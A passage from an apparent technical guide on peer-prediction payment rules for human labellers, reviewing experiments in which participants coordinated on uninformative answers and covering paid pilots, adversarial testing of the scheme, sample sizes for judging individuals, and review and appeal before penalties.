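Simulations can't predict whether people will find a dishonest strategy. *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested whether they would, using 861 games played by 1,988 people on Mechanical Turk. In each round, every player secretly received M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which one they had. The players in a game drew from the same source, so one player's sweet was evidence about the others'. In four versions of the game, a player's reward depended on what the other players claimed. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and could see a summary of earlier claims, but couldn't talk.

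| Reward rule | Average reward if all are honest | Reward if all give the same answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players, agreeing on M&M's pays best | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| Three players, agreeing on either sweet pays the same | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
| Four players, unanimity isn't an equilibrium | $0.90 | $0.80 | Fewer than 5% settled on a three-to-one split, and none on honesty |
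| Four players, unanimity pays badly | $0.50 | $0.15 | Fewer than 2% settled on M&M's, and none on honesty |
| Flat reward, playing alone | $0.90 | $0.90 | Two-thirds of players were honest in every round |

In the first two versions, at most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. The last two group versions are just as discouraging for a designer, because although their rules largely kept players away from the uninformative equilibrium, many players seemed to answer almost at random instead of honestly.

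The flat-fee players had nobody to copy, so pay wasn't the only difference between the groups. The instructions also made clear that players could claim either sweet. Gao and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that peer prediction may suit tasks where an honest answer takes much more work than a strategic one.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested a task that did take work. Mechanical Turk workers counted the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photograph of a crowd, which showed 34 in total. The researchers told some workers that such images contained 60 devices on average, which gave them an easy number to report. Every payment scheme was meant to pay about 5 cents on average. The table shows how far each group's average count was from 34.

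| Bonus | Error without a hint | Error after the hint of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.07 | 5.63 |
| For a "reasonable count" | 2.25 | 6.66 |
| For matching another worker | 0.35 | 3.34 |
| Peer Truth Serum (simplified) | not tested | 0.80 |
| Bayesian truth serum (simplified) | 7.23 | 11.74 |

Workers offered a bonus for matching answers had an average closer to the truth than workers offered no bonus, even though they could have earned it by coordinating on 60. That difference could be chance. The simplified Peer Truth Serum paid 6 cents for most matches but only 1 cent for matches near 60, and its improvement over no bonus was statistically significant. These results come from a single photograph, and errors in opposite directions cancel out in a group average. The low payment near 60 also gave workers a reason to avoid that number whether or not they had counted.

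This is the study mentioned earlier in which uninformative equilibria caused no apparent trouble, perhaps because so many answers were possible. Faltings and colleagues also point out that Gao's participants played a repeated game that took little effort, unlike normal online work. Preference comparisons fall between these two cases. They take effort, and labellers needn't see each other's reports, but they allow only two answers and people label hundreds of items.

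Classroom evidence is mixed too. In *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading* (2015), de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos report seeing students give every submission the maximum grade. Under a scheme that averages grades, this gives the whole class top marks, a motive that labellers don't have. In *Incentives for Effort in Crowdsourcing Using the Peer Truth Serum*, Radanovic, Faltings and Jurca describe an experiment at EPFL, a Swiss university, in which they gave students extra credit for grading quizzes. Burrell and Schoenebeck report that students rewarded by a version of the Peer Truth Serum graded more accurately than those under simpler schemes, but nobody knows whether they worked harder or just gamed the scheme less. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, finds a later test on long-term forecasting unconvincing.

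### Running a paid pilot

A pilot should randomly assign contributors to the new rule or to flat pay with the same expected earnings, and hide items with known answers in both groups' work. The Prolific experiment on gold questions had no flat-pay group. Each group must answer about 1,100 known items for the pilot to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 80%. That requires 55 people per group with 20 hidden items each, or somewhat more because some people are consistently more accurate than others.

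The developer should also ask whether contributors understood the rule, because a rule that people misunderstand can do worse than a flat fee, even if honest reporting is an equilibrium in theory. In the counting experiment, 28.5% of workers under the Bayesian truth serum found the task difficult, compared with 9% under the other schemes, and fewer of them thought the instructions were clear.

A separate group, including experienced labellers who know the shortcuts, should then try to cheat the scheme. The developer can give them the full rules, let them talk to each other and use chatbots, and offer a prize for the method that earns the most per hour without careful reading. The developer pays their winnings from a test budget and keeps their labels out of the dataset. If the best trick earns more per hour than honest work, the scheme isn't ready to use.

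A short pilot can miss behaviour that people learn over time. In the first version of the candy game, only 8% of games began with everyone claiming M&M's, compared with about 46% after 20 rounds. Players earned an average of $1.13, while honest groups would have earned $0.91. Rising peer scores are therefore a warning sign if accuracy on known items is flat or falling. With 1,000 fresh gold answers a month across the whole project, a drop from 80% to 75% would be clearly distinguishable from chance. The developer should also repeat the simulated strategies on new labels, since a better chatbot can make an old rule unsafe.

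### How many items it takes to judge one person

Judging an individual takes much more data per person. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, a careful reader in the labelling example averages 0.18 per item and a guesser averages 0. Each person's score has a standard deviation of about 0.7 per item. Suppose the developer sets a cut-off halfway between the averages, at 0.09. To misjudge only 5% of each group, it needs

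(1.645 × 0.7 / 0.09)² ≈ 164 items

per person, where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a bell curve. To misjudge only 1%, it needs about 330.

These figures use one random comparison across items for each shared item. Zhang and colleagues note that the developer can instead average over all the possible comparisons, which removes about half of the random variation and cuts the requirement to about 84 items. If half of a careful reader's peers guess, the reader averages only 0.09, and the basic version needs about 650 items. The developer would need about 4,100 items from each person to distinguish people who read everything from those who skip a fifth of their items, with the same 5% error rates.

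A single bonus at the cut-off would have the same weakness as a pass mark on gold questions. Over 164 items, the bonus has to be about $36 to make reading everything better than guessing everything. But a labeller who skips a fifth of the items saves $6.56 in effort and loses only about $4 in expected bonus. Pay that rises steadily with the total score avoids this problem, although at $1.11 a point a careful reader would earn about $33, give or take $10.

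Dismissing people below the cut-off would be worse. If 100 of 1,000 contributors guess, the 164-item test flags 95 of them along with 45 careful readers, who make up about a third of those flagged. If only 20 guess, careful readers make up nearly three-quarters. With monthly testing, a careful reader has a 46% chance of being flagged at least once in a year.

A low score should lead to a review before any penalty. Suppose an expert who hasn't seen the score checks 50 of the contributor's other labels on items with clear answers, and the contributor passes if at least 33 are right. Fewer than 1% of careful readers would fail, and about 2% of guessers would pass. For personal preferences, the reviewer should instead look for evidence of effort, such as written reasons that refer to the answers.

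Faltings and colleagues consider it very harsh even to reject a worker's results, because too many rejections can get the worker excluded from the platform. A contributor who fails the review should therefore be able to appeal to a second person. She needs to know which labels are in dispute, even if the developer keeps its detection methods secret, and she should get back any lost bonus if she wins. Shnayder and colleagues mention a similar approach in peer grading, where students flag overly harsh feedback for the instructor to review.

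The developer should record what share of flagged people these reviews and appeals clear. In the example with 100 guessers, it should expect to clear about a third. If it clears a much larger share, either there are fewer guessers than it assumed or the rule is penalising something else, such as sincere minority views.
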